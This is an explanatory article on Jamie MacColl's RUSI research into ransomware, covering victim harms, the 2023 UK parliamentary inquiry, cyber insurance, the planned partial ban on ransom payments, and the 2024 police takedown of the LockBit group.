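# Jamie MacColl on ransomware and how AI changes the cyber threat

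## Ransomware as a national security threat: the victim research and the 2023 parliamentary inquiry

Ransomware is a form of extortion in which criminals lock an organisation's computer systems, steal its data, or do both, and then demand payment. The word used to mean only the malicious software that locked the systems, but it now also covers attacks in which some groups steal data and threaten to publish it without locking anything. Victims include companies of every size, hospitals, schools and local councils. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, counted ransomware among the most acute cyber threats to the country.

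Jamie MacColl studies ransomware as a senior research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. He took a degree in War Studies at King's College London and then an MPhil at Cambridge, where he researched British policy towards Russia since the Cold War. Before RUSI he analysed cyber threats for companies and public bodies at Orpheus Cyber, according to RUSI's *Jamie MacColl*, a staff biography that also mentions his band, Bombay Bicycle Club. He represents RUSI at the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of more than 80 countries that cooperate against ransomware, according to the notes to RUSI's *Ep.110 Ransomware in our age of Disorder with Jamie MacColl*. Kelly Butler of the insurance broker Marsh, who appeared beside him in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), said he had been "very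 involved" in the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-government body that rates the severity of cyber incidents.

Much of MacColl's work concerns whether governments treat ransomware as a crime, which they can leave mainly to the police, or as a threat to national security, which brings in ministers, the intelligence agencies and much more money.

### How an attack runs

Attackers first need access to a network, and they seldom choose the victim beforehand. They scan the internet for software flaws and badly secured remote-login services, send deceptive emails, or buy access from an access broker, a criminal who specialises in breaking into networks. According to *The Scourge of Ransomware* (MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues, 2024), the intruders usually then work their way up to an administrator account that controls the whole network. They look for the critical systems and the backups, and only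 then run the software that encrypts the files, which can disable thousands of machines at once. They often wait for the end of the week or a public holiday, when the victim will be slow to react.

Since late 2019, many groups have also stolen data before locking systems, so that they can demand one payment to restore the systems and another to keep the data private. This tactic, called double extortion, gives them leverage over organisations that have good backups and could otherwise rebuild without paying.

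The criminals then negotiate the ransom, and can use the victim's stolen accounts and insurance policies to work out how much to ask for. If the victim stalls, they may name it on a public leak site, telephone its staff or write to its customers. Before locking one private school's systems, attackers emailed parents offering a 10% discount on fees for quick payment into an account the attackers controlled. Some groups also flood a victim's website with traffic to knock it offline, though the security company Unit 42 saw this in only 2% of the ransomware cases it handled in 2022.

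Few criminals do all of this themselves. Under the dominant arrangement, ransomware-as-a-service, one group maintains the software and the brand, while affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Brokers, negotiators and money launderers sell their services to both. MacColl explained this division of labour to a House of Commons sub-committee in 2025, using the attacks on Marks & Spencer and other British retailers as an example. According to the transcript on the website Beyond the Vote, he told MPs that a loose network called Scattered Spider, probably made up mostly of young English speakers in the West, had reportedly gained the access and then used off-the-shelf Russian services to deploy the ransomware. A few individuals may have gained the access, while the enterprise behind the ransomware was probably larger. Such enterprises vary widely in size. Conti had dozens or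 even hundreds of people in specialised roles, according to its leaked chat logs, while other groups may have fewer than ten.

### What the victims reported

Press coverage of ransomware tends to focus on money, since ransoms and lost production can be priced. In *Beyond the Bottom Line*, a RUSI commentary from November 2022, MacColl, Pia Hüsch and Jason Nurse argued that this focus made the crime seem abstract to politicians and the public. They also admitted that nobody had good evidence about the other harm, partly because victims prefer not to talk.

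RUSI and the University of Kent carried out the January 2024 study to get them talking, with some of the funding coming from the NCSC. The researchers held 42 interviews between November 2022 and March 2023. Twenty were with victims, including four in education, three technology companies, two local authorities, two government agencies and one foreign government. The other 22 were with people who deal with attacks professionally: seven incident responders (the specialists who remove intruders and restore systems), four outside lawyers, three insurance claims handlers, two NCSC officials, two law enforcement officers and four others. The researchers also held two workshops, with 26 and 21 participants, to gather more material and test the themes.

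MacColl and colleagues sort the harms that interviewees described into three orders. First-order harms fall on the organisation under attack and its staff. One victim in education lost the use of more than 10,000 computers. Teachers at an academy trust permanently lost their teaching materials, in some cases 20 years' worth. A charity had to delay collecting £3 million in membership renewals by a month. The researchers give particular weight to the strain on people because interviewees repeatedly told them it was overlooked. IT staff fared worst, since they understood how bad things were and often blamed themselves. One victim had a heart attack that needed surgery and cited the stress of managing the incident as a key factor. A law enforcement officer knew of an IT worker who had taken their own life after an attack.

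Second-order harms affect those who depend on the victim. When criminals broke into Capita, a large British outsourcing company, they took data belonging to more than 90 of its customers. A lawyer who handles such cases thought customers could be slightly worse off than the direct victim, because they must rely on the victim for information it does not yet have.

Third-order harms are the cumulative effects on a country's economy, society and national security. One interviewee, who had lived through a long attack on a developing country's customs system, described how imports and exports stopped and fruit rotted at the docks. These effects came from one very large incident rather than many small ones added together, and that difference matters for the argument about national security.

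Two of the findings contradict common belief. Victims fear for their reputation more than they usually need to, since clients are often sympathetic. The researchers also found no evidence that criminals systematically reuse stolen personal data for fraud. A ransomware negotiator valued one person's record at $1 to $4, and specialists need weeks or months to sort a stolen dataset, so extortion is more profitable. It follows that people downstream suffer more when attackers lock systems than when they leak files, and that paying a ransom to have data deleted may protect victims less than they suppose.

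Interviews like these can show that a harm occurs and how it comes about, but not how common it is. The sample leaned towards the public sector, contained very few small businesses, and included only organisations willing to discuss their experience. None of the victims interviewed had gone out of business, but bankrupt companies are hard to find and interview, and the responders and insurers might never have met a company that could not afford their services. The researchers also did not interview patients, tenants or other indirect victims, so what they report about those groups comes from press coverage, earlier research and the professionals.

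### Hackney and the Irish health service

Two attacks that the study draws on show how the orders of harm connect. In October 2020, a group using ransomware called Pysa attacked Hackney Council in London. The first-order harms were a full recovery that took more than two years and the £12.2 million the council had spent on it by October 2022.

Residents bore the second-order harms. Staff could not process land registry searches, and MacColl, Hüsch and Nurse noted in their RUSI commentary that this was enough to depress the local housing market. One tenant's home suffered damp, mould and leaks after the council lost its records of the property. A disabled woman told a journalist that she had gone without social care for several months and could not wash herself. According to a news report of July 2022, a family of seven had to leave their home because the council could not update their housing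 benefit. The third-order harm was to the council's other spending. Hackney had already taken some of the deepest budget cuts in the country, and it paid for the recovery out of what remained.

The Conti group's 2021 attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive is the clearer example of physical harm. It stopped radiotherapy at five centres and disrupted the cancer treatment of 513 patients. Several participants in the study called it one of the most damaging cases they had seen. It is harder to establish whether such attacks kill people. MacColl and colleagues cite an estimate that between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, died as a result of ransomware incidents between 2016 and 2021. They also cite a survey in which 24% of American healthcare professionals said that deaths had risen at their hospital after an attack. The survey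 deserves less weight than the estimate because it records impressions.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, gave evidence alongside MacColl in 2025. In the Beyond the Vote transcript, he recalls that in the Irish case an entire national health service's appointments system collapsed without the authority in charge breaching any regulation. The breach came four days later, when the criminals released some medical data. He said British law is roughly the same in many areas, in that it pushes organisations to guard personal data but does much less to make them keep services running. That priority looks wrong given the study's finding that locked systems hurt people more than leaked files do.

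### From crime to national security

The argument for treating ransomware as a national security threat is that police forces cannot manage the problem one case at a time. Attackers take whatever access they can get, so they hit hospitals, councils and suppliers that a more selective criminal might avoid. Public bodies with old systems and small budgets are easy to break into. Many other organisations depend on these victims. An attack in August 2022 on Advanced, which supplies software to the National Health Service (NHS), disrupted services for months, and an American study found that care also got worse at hospitals next to one under attack. Repeated attacks use up public money and may wear down confidence in the state. Hostile governments also benefit. North Korea earns revenue from ransomware, and Russia, which shelters many of the criminals, sees its adversaries weakened with little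 effort of its own.

Most victims are single organisations, and to them an attack is plainly a crime. Aidan Larkin, who runs the asset recovery company Asset Reality, told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in April 2023 that a business in Devon or Cornwall will not feel caught up in a national security issue. In the same session, recorded in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), MacColl answered that victims do experience a crime, but that the attacks taken together, including those on small and medium-sized firms, do enough harm to society to threaten national security.

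That claim goes further than the evidence on small firms. MacColl's team interviewed hardly any of them and concedes "significant knowledge gaps" about the effect of ransomware at national level. Official counts do not fill those gaps. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had recorded 1,940 ransomware incidents since the second quarter of 2019, but it counts only those that put personal data at risk. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads police operations against ransomware groups, estimates that fewer than 10% of victims report to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre. Researchers in Germany observed a sharp fall in local people's trust in government after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital, but MacColl's team found little sign that ransomware had reduced the British public's confidence in the NCSC or the police.

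Fraud poses a harder problem for the argument that ransomware's accumulated damage makes it a national security threat. In *Organised Cybercrime*, a RUSI commentary he wrote alone, MacColl grants that online fraud probably affects more people in the UK and causes greater economic losses, so by that measure fraud would have the stronger claim. He replies that ransomware stops services the country relies on, from bin collections and social care to essential healthcare. This argument is better than the one from accumulated damage, but narrower. It clearly covers the attacks on Hackney and the Irish health service, but it covers an attack on an accountancy firm only if one of the firm's clients provides an essential service.

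By the time of the 2024 study, the United States, Germany, Canada and the UK all described ransomware as a national security threat. A notice for a February 2025 RUSI event, Hurst Publishers' *The Rise of Ransomware as a National Security Threat w/ Max Smeets*, treats this as generally agreed. Seppanen and MacColl (2025), however, complain in *The Forgotten War* that scholars of cyber conflict have mostly ignored ransomware. They say that attacks on hospitals, ports and energy infrastructure, and the state operations launched in retaliation, look much like the conflict those scholars had long imagined, except that criminals and police forces do most of the fighting.

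### The parliamentary inquiry

The Joint Committee, made up of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry into ransomware in October 2022. MacColl appeared on 24 April 2023 with Larkin, Emily Taylor of Oxford Information Labs, and John Carlin, a former acting US deputy attorney general. The chair, Margaret Beckett, asked whether governments should treat ransomware primarily as a national security threat or as criminal activity, and all four witnesses thought it was both.

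MacColl also said that ransomware will not get the priority and resources it needs unless politicians and the security agencies regard it as a national security threat. He thought the NCSC and the NCA already did, but he was not sure about the rest of government and the intelligence community, because they concentrate on hostile states and terrorism and are not comfortable with cybercrime. His point about resources is plausible, but it is not evidence that ransomware is a national security threat, since anyone who wanted more money for a neglected crime could make the same case.

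MacColl was also more pessimistic than Carlin about the trend. Carlin credited new American tactics with a fall in attacks and payments during 2022. MacColl replied that the numbers had already risen again, and that the security company NCC Group had counted more victims on leak sites in March 2023 than in any previous month. Lord Dannatt asked whether the rise was real or whether victims had just become more willing to report attacks. MacColl told the Joint Committee that it was hard to say with any certainty. Most of the figures come from security companies' caseloads or from the leak sites, so they depend in large part on what the criminals choose to post. He suggested also tracking the criminals' income, which some industry reports showed falling even while attacks held steady.

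He also submitted written evidence that spring. On 15 November, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy questioned the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden; the security minister, Tom Tugendhat; and the head of the NCSC.

The committee published its report, *A hostage to fortune*, on 13 December 2023. It concluded that the UK faced a high risk of a catastrophic ransomware attack "at any moment" and that the government had not planned properly for one. It wanted ministers to make ransomware "a more pressing political priority" (quoted in NCC Group's *News reaction*, 2023), and it singled out the former home secretary, Suella Braverman, for showing too little interest. RUSI announced that the report drew extensively on its research and on MacColl's evidence, so the committee's conclusions are better read as a sign of his influence than as independent support for his argument.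 MacColl called the report one of the clearest accounts yet of the problem and thought its criticism fair, but pointed out that other governments had also struggled to change the incentives of Russian ransomware groups. In Infosecurity magazine's *UK at High Risk of Catastrophic Ransomware Attack, Government Ill-Prepared* (2023), he urged more open discussion with the public, including about what the government does to prevent and respond to attacks.

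The government's formal reply, published on 11 March 2024, did not satisfy the committee. In a statement that day, *JCNSS* (2024), the committee accused ministers of an "ostrich strategy" and of short-term thinking that left the country open to a severely damaging attack. The Record reported the accusation in *UK government's ransomware failings leave country 'exposed and unprepared'*.

A year later, on 3 March 2025, a new set of Joint Committee members asked MacColl what had changed. He praised the police for breaking up the most prolific ransomware group of the time. He said nothing significant had happened on policy between the 2023 report and the start of the Home Office's consultation on a partial ban on ransom payments. The criminals had kept the same business model because it still made money.

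MacColl was most critical of how the state treats victims. He could think of few other crimes where officials' first instinct was to restrict how victims recover. An organisation could not call in the NCSC or the police to remove intruders from its network. He said there were "no flashing blue lights" unless the victim was a central government department or a particularly critical piece of national infrastructure. Most victims have to turn to private firms for that help, and many reach those firms through an insurance policy, which the vast majority of British organisations do not have.

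## Who pays: cyber insurance and the British plan to ban some ransom payments

Many policymakers and security specialists blame insurers for the growth of ransomware. They argue that an insurer will often prefer paying a ransom to covering weeks of lost business, and that a policy gives a small firm money it could not otherwise raise. Some add that criminals look for victims with insurance. MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay than uninsured ones.

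The seven authors came from RUSI and three universities, and the NCSC funded the work. Between September 2021 and February 2022 they interviewed 65 people: 30 from the insurance industry, 18 from cyber security, seven from organisations that buy cover, six from government and law enforcement, three lawyers and one academic. They then checked their themes at a workshop with 49 participants.

### How insurers influence a victim

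Interviewees almost unanimously said that insurers do not tell victims whether to pay. Even incident responders who thought the insurance industry had fuelled ransomware agreed. The best-known counterexample is Lake City in Florida, whose spokesperson told the news organisation ProPublica in 2019 that "our insurance company made the decision for us". Someone directly involved told the researchers that the advice had really come from an outside lawyer, on a call with so many people that the spokesperson mixed them up. This account weakens the example but does not disprove it, because it is one person's anonymous recollection against a public statement.

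Insurers have some control over ransom payments. Most policies reimburse a ransom after the victim has paid it, and many require the insurer's written consent before the payment. Insurers say they consent only as a last resort, but few policies define "last resort". One American broker had never seen an insurer overrule a victim who had decided to pay. The main exception is a payment that might breach sanctions, which forbid sending money to listed people and groups.

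Insurers have more influence through their panels, the lists of lawyers, responders and negotiators whom their customers can call. These specialists may find a free decryption key, repair damaged backups or judge that a threat to leak data is not credible. Cover for lost business also gives victims more time to decide. A director at a firm that had managed hundreds of negotiations said that delaying the decision by even a few days makes payment less likely. But panels can also push victims towards paying. Some lawyers, worried about lawsuits and regulators, look more favourably on paying to keep stolen data private, and at least one firm reportedly took a percentage of every ransom it handled.

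A leaked training manual from the Conti group told affiliates to search a victim's files for words such as "insurance" and "underwriting". Once criminals know the policy limit, a negotiator will struggle to claim that the victim can't pay, and MacColl and colleagues accept that this inflates some ransoms. They found much less evidence that criminals target victims for being insured. Access brokers' advertisements usually list a victim's country, revenue, industry and number of devices, and seldom mention insurance.

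Interviews cannot settle whether insurance makes payment more likely. Nearly half the interviewees worked in insurance and had a reason to reject that claim, although the responders' agreement with them is some evidence against it. A proper test would compare insured and uninsured victims of similar size after similar attacks, but uninsured victims seldom have to tell anyone what they paid. The researchers also acknowledge that insurance may have encouraged payment in earlier years, when insurers asked fewer questions and ransoms were smaller.

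The effect of insurance may also differ from one attack to the next. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper that MacColl co-wrote, found opinion divided on whether insured victims pay more readily. Its model reconciles the two views by accounting for how badly an attack disrupts the business and whether the criminals have stolen sensitive data. Insurance could then raise the chance of payment in some attacks and lower it in others, and an average across all attacks would hide both effects.

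### Fewer and smaller ransoms

The 2023 paper opposes both an outright ban on ransom payments and stopping insurers from covering them. It aims for "ransom discipline", meaning that fewer victims pay and ransoms are smaller. The idea comes from Anja Shortland's work on kidnap insurance. MacColl, Shortland and Tom Keatinge developed the comparison between kidnapping and ransomware in RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, and tested it with 25 specialists in the two fields.

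Four of the nine recommendations in the 2023 paper would use insurers' contracts and panels of response firms to change what victims do. Insurers would agree on the conditions for treating a payment as a last resort: a sanctions check, a report to law enforcement and written evidence that the victim has exhausted the alternatives. They would also require written records of negotiations and choose response firms that have a record of avoiding payment, work with law enforcement and comply with money-laundering rules. Every policy covering ransomware would require the customer to notify Action Fraud and the NCSC before paying, and regulators would step in if insurers did not act.

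The government would commission a study of the response firms and consider an official quality scheme for them. It would explore licensing the companies that send cryptocurrency to criminals on victims' behalf, and in the meantime make them register as money service businesses. The Home Office and the NCA would make sure suspicious activity reports, the standard way of flagging possible money laundering, worked for reporting ransoms. The government would encourage insurers to file them. The NCSC would try sending its Early Warning alerts to policyholders through an insurer, and would take insurance staff on secondment.

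The recommendations on contracts depend on insurers keeping their conditions strict despite competition. The same paper describes how competition earlier drove them to cut prices and widen cover until ransomware losses forced them to stop. A customer who dislikes strict conditions can look for a laxer insurer. Such conditions would also miss most British victims. A government survey in 2023 found that only 7% of businesses had a dedicated cyber policy, and 30% had some kind of cover. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place*, another paper from the same project, that insurance can at best help those able to get it.

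### What the government proposed, and what remains

The government chose to legislate. The Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) put three measures out for consultation from 14 January to 8 April 2025.

The first was a ban on ransom payments by all public bodies and by regulated owners and operators of critical national infrastructure, the services a country cannot do without. On 3 December 2026, the government confirmed the ban. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) lists hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs among those the ban will cover. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites BBC reporting that the ban will also apply when criminals have only stolen data, and that organisations that break it will face fines.

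The second measure, the payment prevention regime, was for everyone else. A victim who wanted to pay would have needed permission from a new 24-hour unit, and paying without it would have been illegal. Home Office officials said the unit would aim to give an initial response within 72 hours and would base its decision mainly on whether the money might reach a sanctioned group. The government committed to developing this regime in July 2025, but the December 2026 announcement did not mention it. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that victims will now have to disclose a payment only after making it. Officials will therefore have no chance to stop a payment that breaches sanctions. The authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

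The government has kept a narrower version of the third measure, mandatory reporting. Officials had hoped to cover every victim, but the duty will now apply only to medium and large organisations. They must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a further report after 28 days. Smaller businesses can report voluntarily, as more than 300 did in the past year.

The measures, including the new ban, are not yet law. Ministers intend to put them into a forthcoming National Security Bill, which Parliament would then have to pass.

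### The industry's objections

On 25 February 2025, while the consultation was open, RUSI held a half-day workshop for 38 people. Most worked in industry, as heads of security at infrastructure companies, lawyers, incident responders or insurers, and some were regulators and officials. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) summarised the discussion without naming speakers. The objections it reports are the participants' and not necessarily MacColl's. Some participants' firms earn money by helping victims respond, which can include arranging payments, so those firms had a commercial interest in keeping payment lawful.

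Participants doubted that the ban would deter anyone, because few opportunistic attackers would study how Britain defines critical infrastructure. The ban would also cost criminals little, since British victims probably make up a single-digit percentage of the world total. Participants feared long outages and bankruptcies, especially among schools, councils and small firms that cannot afford better defences. Some expected large private operators to pay through offices abroad. They also asked what ministers would do if a hospital could save lives only by paying.

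Many wanted more financial and technical help for victims before any ban took effect, and the report recommends such help. It also recommends that the Home Office ask threat specialists at the NCSC and NCA for private views on whether the ban would deter attacks, and work out how to make multinational companies comply. Their compliance may depend on other countries adopting bans of their own.

Some participants thought the payment prevention regime's 72-hour target was too slow for a company in crisis, and others doubted that the unit would meet it. Participants also disliked the idea of officials who could "play God" with a company's survival, but they accepted that having to ask first would make some victims reconsider paying. They wanted the government to define an adequate sanctions check, which it currently leaves victims, insurers and payment firms to judge. The report also called for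 clarity on appeals and penalties.

MacColl and colleagues also suggested a lighter alternative, in which victims would not need permission to pay but would have to report the payment to the government, including the amount and the criminals' wallet details. The December 2026 plan is close to this.

Mandatory reporting was the most popular of the three measures. Participants thought it was the most cost-effective and the least likely to hurt victims. Many wanted it introduced first, because nobody could judge the other two without knowing how many attacks there were. They asked for a simple form and for useful information in return, since victims often feel that nothing comes of their reports. The government now plans to exempt small firms, which would spare them paperwork but leave officials knowing least about these victims, the group MacColl's earlier research also covered least.

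### Where MacColl stands

The government responded to the consultation in July 2025. In The Record's *UK moves forward with plans for mandatory reporting of ransomware attacks*, MacColl welcomed the proposals as a sign that ministers were taking ransomware more seriously, but said he could not see criminals taking a targeted ban into account. In his view, the ban risked making recovery harder for infrastructure operators without making attacks on them less likely. He supported mandatory reporting, provided that the NCA received significantly more funding to use the information.

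He also pointed out that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would raise security standards, defined critical infrastructure much more narrowly than the ransomware proposals did. Some operators could therefore lose the option of paying a ransom without facing any new requirement to improve their defences.

MacColl has consistently opposed bans. He and his co-authors rejected an outright ban in 2023, and in 2025 he doubted a partial one. In between, he joined a panel with Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, who had revived the debate in early 2024 by arguing for a ban. The discussion is recorded in RUSI's *Should the Government Ban Ransomware Payments?*. MacColl's position on reporting has changed more. The 2023 paper mainly proposed using insurance contracts to make victims report, with regulators as a fallback, but by 2025 he welcomed a legal duty to do so.

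### A hospital supplier with no backups

Suppose a private company with 300 staff analyses blood tests for several hospitals. Criminals encrypt its systems and backups and demand £2 million. Each day offline costs the company £200,000. It can rebuild in 40 days, or in 15 with the criminals' key. The figures are invented, but the target is realistic. *UK Government's take on ransomware*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which provides diagnostic services to the NHS.

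Today the company's board decides whether to pay the ransom. Lawyers and negotiators advise it, and if the company has an insurer, the insurer may have to agree to the payment before reimbursing it. The hospitals and their patients have no vote. Refusing would cost the company £8 million in lost business, while paying would cost £5 million (£3 million in lost business and a £2 million ransom). Unless sanctions rule it out, the board will probably pay, and it will probably get a decryption key. One recovery firm reported in 2021 that 99% of its clients who paid had received one.

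Under the government's plan, the company is banned from paying if officials have told it that it counts as critical national infrastructure. In that case, the company or its insurer loses another £3 million, and the hospitals go 25 more days without its tests. Otherwise, the company can still pay, but it must report the attack within 72 hours and disclose the payment afterwards. The £90 million that the government announced alongside the ban will help small and medium-sized businesses use NCSC services, but it would not cover losses like these.

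The ban would keep £2 million from the criminals. Any benefit would go to future victims, most of them outside Britain, while the harm would fall immediately on the company, the hospitals and the patients.

### Would a ban work?

Supporters of a ban argue that criminals attack because victims pay, so they would have less reason to attack hospitals and councils that never pay. Sceptics, including MacColl, reply that most attackers are opportunists. That is true of how they break in, but the 2023 insurance paper also describes a later stage at which they choose which victims to pursue. An affiliate may have access to many networks at once, and probably favours victims with large revenues or in sectors that cannot tolerate downtime. Even affiliates who know nothing about British law may learn to spend their time elsewhere if enough British hospitals refuse to pay.

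The sceptics' argument is weaker for hospitals and schools, which anyone can recognise, than for private infrastructure operators. The government will tell those operators privately that the ban covers them and will not publish a list. When Alexander Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, a government spokesperson did not respond.

Criminals might instead turn to private companies outside the ban, which Zorz does not rule out. But criminals who ignore the ban will not change targets because of it, so critics cannot give equal weight to this objection and the one about opportunism. If attacks did move from hospitals to accountancy firms, ministers could reasonably call that an improvement, even though the firms would be worse off.

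Secret payments are a narrower problem. Workshop participants agreed that many organisations would obey the ban, and a public hospital would struggle to hide both a long outage and a large payment. A multinational could more easily pay through a subsidiary. Fines and mandatory reporting make that riskier, but British officials may never learn of a payment that a foreign parent company makes.

The loss of services is the most serious objection to a ban, because a ransom may be the only quick way for a victim without backups to restore care. Supporters can answer that an exemption for emergencies would give criminals a reason to create them. They are probably right, but a ban without exemptions would harm patients unless hospitals and their suppliers first had working backups and outside help. The objection is weak when criminals have only stolen data, because payment then restores no service.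 The victim also cannot check that the criminals have deleted their copies, and paying reportedly makes a second demand more likely. The government plans to ban both kinds of payment, but the case for a ban is much stronger for stolen data than for locked systems.

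## Breaking up ransomware groups: LockBit and international cooperation

A payment ban is meant to cut off ransomware groups' income by stopping victims from paying. Police can also disrupt the groups directly, as the NCA did in February 2024 when it led an operation against LockBit, then the world's most prolific ransomware group.

LockBit had run a ransomware-as-a-service business since 2020. Its core team supplied the ransomware, a control panel for running attacks, a leak site, and a tool called Stealbit for copying victims' data. It had 194 affiliates, according to the National Crime Agency's web page *Operation Cronos*. They attacked more than 2,500 organisations and extorted over $500 million, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026). In 2023 LockBit accounted for 25% of the victims named on leak sites, and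 its closest rival for 12%, according to figures from the security company Secureworks in Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025). An attack in January 2023 stopped Royal Mail's international deliveries for weeks. Royal Mail refused to pay the ransom demand of more than £60 million.

### The takeover

The National Crime Agency (NCA) and the FBI, with partners from nine other countries, covertly investigated LockBit and got inside its network. They seized its leak site on 19 February 2024, and the NCA announced the operation the next day in *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. Investigators took over the system that affiliates used to build and carry out attacks. They also obtained LockBit's source code, a large amount of intelligence about its affiliates, and more than 1,000 decryption keys, which they offered to victims. The taskforce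 seized Stealbit's infrastructure in three countries and took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates. Authorities also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

Arrests played a small part. Police detained one person in Poland and another in Ukraine, and the United States had two more defendants in custody. American prosecutors also indicted two Russians, whom they were unlikely to bring to court.

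The NCA then used LockBit's own leak site to discredit it. For a week, the NCA posted daily about LockBit on the site where the group had threatened its victims, including a list of affiliates and help for victims. The site also advertised a $10 million reward for information on "LockBitSupp", the alias of the group's alleged leader, as the World Economic Forum's *LockBit* (2024) describes. At the end of the week, the NCA took the site down.

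This publicity was meant to weaken affiliates' trust in LockBit. A ransomware group can rent new servers within days, but its affiliates have to trust it to keep their identities secret and run a reliable service. Paul Foster, head of the NCA's cyber crime unit, told Computer Weekly that the agency could have focused on the leader, the technology or mass arrests. He thought the operation worked because police combined all three in a planned sequence and publicly explained what they had done.

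Investigators also found that LockBit still held data from some victims who had paid, despite promising to delete it. The National Crime Agency did not say how many victims this affected, so we can't tell from this how often criminals break such promises. But the evidence came from the group's own servers, and it strengthens the case for making the British payment ban cover payments over stolen data.

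LockBit was back before the end of February. On 5 May, police revived the sites they had seized, and an American indictment followed on 7 May, according to the timeline in Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* (2024). Investigators named LockBitSupp, who had promised affiliates anonymity and had until then remained anonymous himself, as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national.

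### What LockBit did next

A year after the takeover, Foster said that nobody had reported a LockBit attack in the UK for more than four months, and that the remnants of the group had little credibility. But Greg Linares of the security company Huntress told Computer Weekly that LockBit was still carrying out attacks, mostly on governments and hospitals, and had turned to larger targets to recover its income and reputation. Huntress had begun to see a new version of the ransomware, LockBit 4.0.

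In May 2025, the database behind the control panel for LockBit's affiliates was leaked. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Oosthoek, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses the database to study how the group ran its business after the police operation.

The group then released another version, LockBit 5. By 22 August 2026 its leak site had carried 336 posts, according to RansomLook's tracking page *Lockbit5*. That month LockBit claimed to have stolen data from US Bank and gave it 14 days to pay. The bank said it had no indication that anyone had entered its network, according to SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026).

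LockBit named 26 victims in one week of June 2026 and 33 in the next, but only four to ten a week from early August, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). It has recovered enough to have weeks busier than its average before the takeover, which was about 12 victims a week (2,500 over four years). The comparison is rough, because the older total may include victims who paid and never appeared on a leak site, while the recent claims come from the criminals and nobody has verified them.

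The market as a whole recovered sooner. Foster said in early 2025 that the ransomware threat had "plateaued, but not decreased", after rising quickly until the takeover. But Secureworks counted 61% more leak-site victims in December 2024 than a year earlier, and 80% more in January 2025. Its researcher Tim Mitchell pointed out that groups name victims who have not paid, so a longer list could mean fewer are paying. He also saw many more groups operating, as LockBit's affiliates joined rivals or set up on their own.

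### MacColl's view of disruption

By December 2025, MacColl thought the policy of disrupting Russian-speaking groups was showing results. In *Local hackers and Russian-speaking cyber criminals stretching UK responses*, MacColl and Lyne (2025) pointed to falling payment rates and a fragmenting criminal market. They gave part of the credit to victims' better defences, and attributed the success against LockBit to the technical infiltration of its systems.

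He had been more doubtful in January that year, when he and Sara Seppanen examined American strategy. The FBI said it had carried out more than 30 disruption operations against ransomware criminals in 2024, and the US government hoped sustained pressure would make the crime unprofitable. Seppanen and MacColl questioned whether ideas developed for rivalry between states would work on criminals who want money and often ignore the risks that restrain governments. They also cited Europol, the EU's police agency, which had observed that damage to the big brands had led experienced affiliates to rely less on those brands' infrastructure and form looser partnerships that are harder to trace.

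MacColl's work presents fragmentation as both a sign of success and an unwanted side effect. Small groups may earn less but be harder to find, so the number of groups cannot show whether disruption is working. Payments are a better measure because they are what the criminals are after, although police operations, better backups and sanctions could all have contributed to the fall in payments.

MacColl has also warned against overestimating what disruption achieves. In The Economist's *How ransomware could cripple countries, not just companies*, he said the groups were adaptable and "growing bolder" after three years of such efforts. He was fairly confident that they still did as much harm to British national security as any hostile state in cyberspace.

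### Grading an operation

Governments now act against ransomware so often that it is hard to tell which actions matter. Virtual Routes, a research organisation where MacColl has also held a post, records them in its Ransomware Countermeasures Tracker. An October 2026 update added 20 developments from July to September and four earlier ones (Virtual Routes, *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable*, 2026). The update included an operation against the KillSec group on 30 September. In *The Ransomware Playbook and How to Disrupt It*, Smeets (2025) divides a ransomware group's work into 11 stages and uses the tracker to compare government action with them.

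A list of operations shows how active governments are, but not what they achieve. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures* offers a way to grade the results without mistaking publicity for impact. Max Smeets and MacColl wrote it with Sophie Williams-Dunning and Bob Herczeg. It is the fourth report in the Pharos series, a joint project of Virtual Routes and RUSI.

The framework has four dimensions. Severity is how badly an operation hurts its target, and scope is how much of the criminal business it reaches. The third dimension, longevity and reversibility, is how long the damage lasts and how easily the criminals can repair it. Signalling value is the message the operation sends to other criminals, victims and governments. Smeets and colleagues also separate effects on one group from effects on the whole criminal market, because an operation can ruin a group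 while its affiliates carry on elsewhere. They apply the framework to the ransomware groups LockBit, REvil and Hive, and to Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware.

The grades below for the LockBit operation are an illustration and not the authors' own.

| Dimension | Effect on LockBit | Effect on the criminal market |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High: the group lost control of its systems, its source code and its affiliates' secrecy | Medium: the dominant brand collapsed, but most affiliates stayed free |
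| Scope | High: police reached servers, money, affiliates and the leader's identity | Low: rival groups kept their systems |
| Longevity and reversibility | Medium: the group returned within days but took much longer to regain volume | Low: leak-site listings were rising again within a year |
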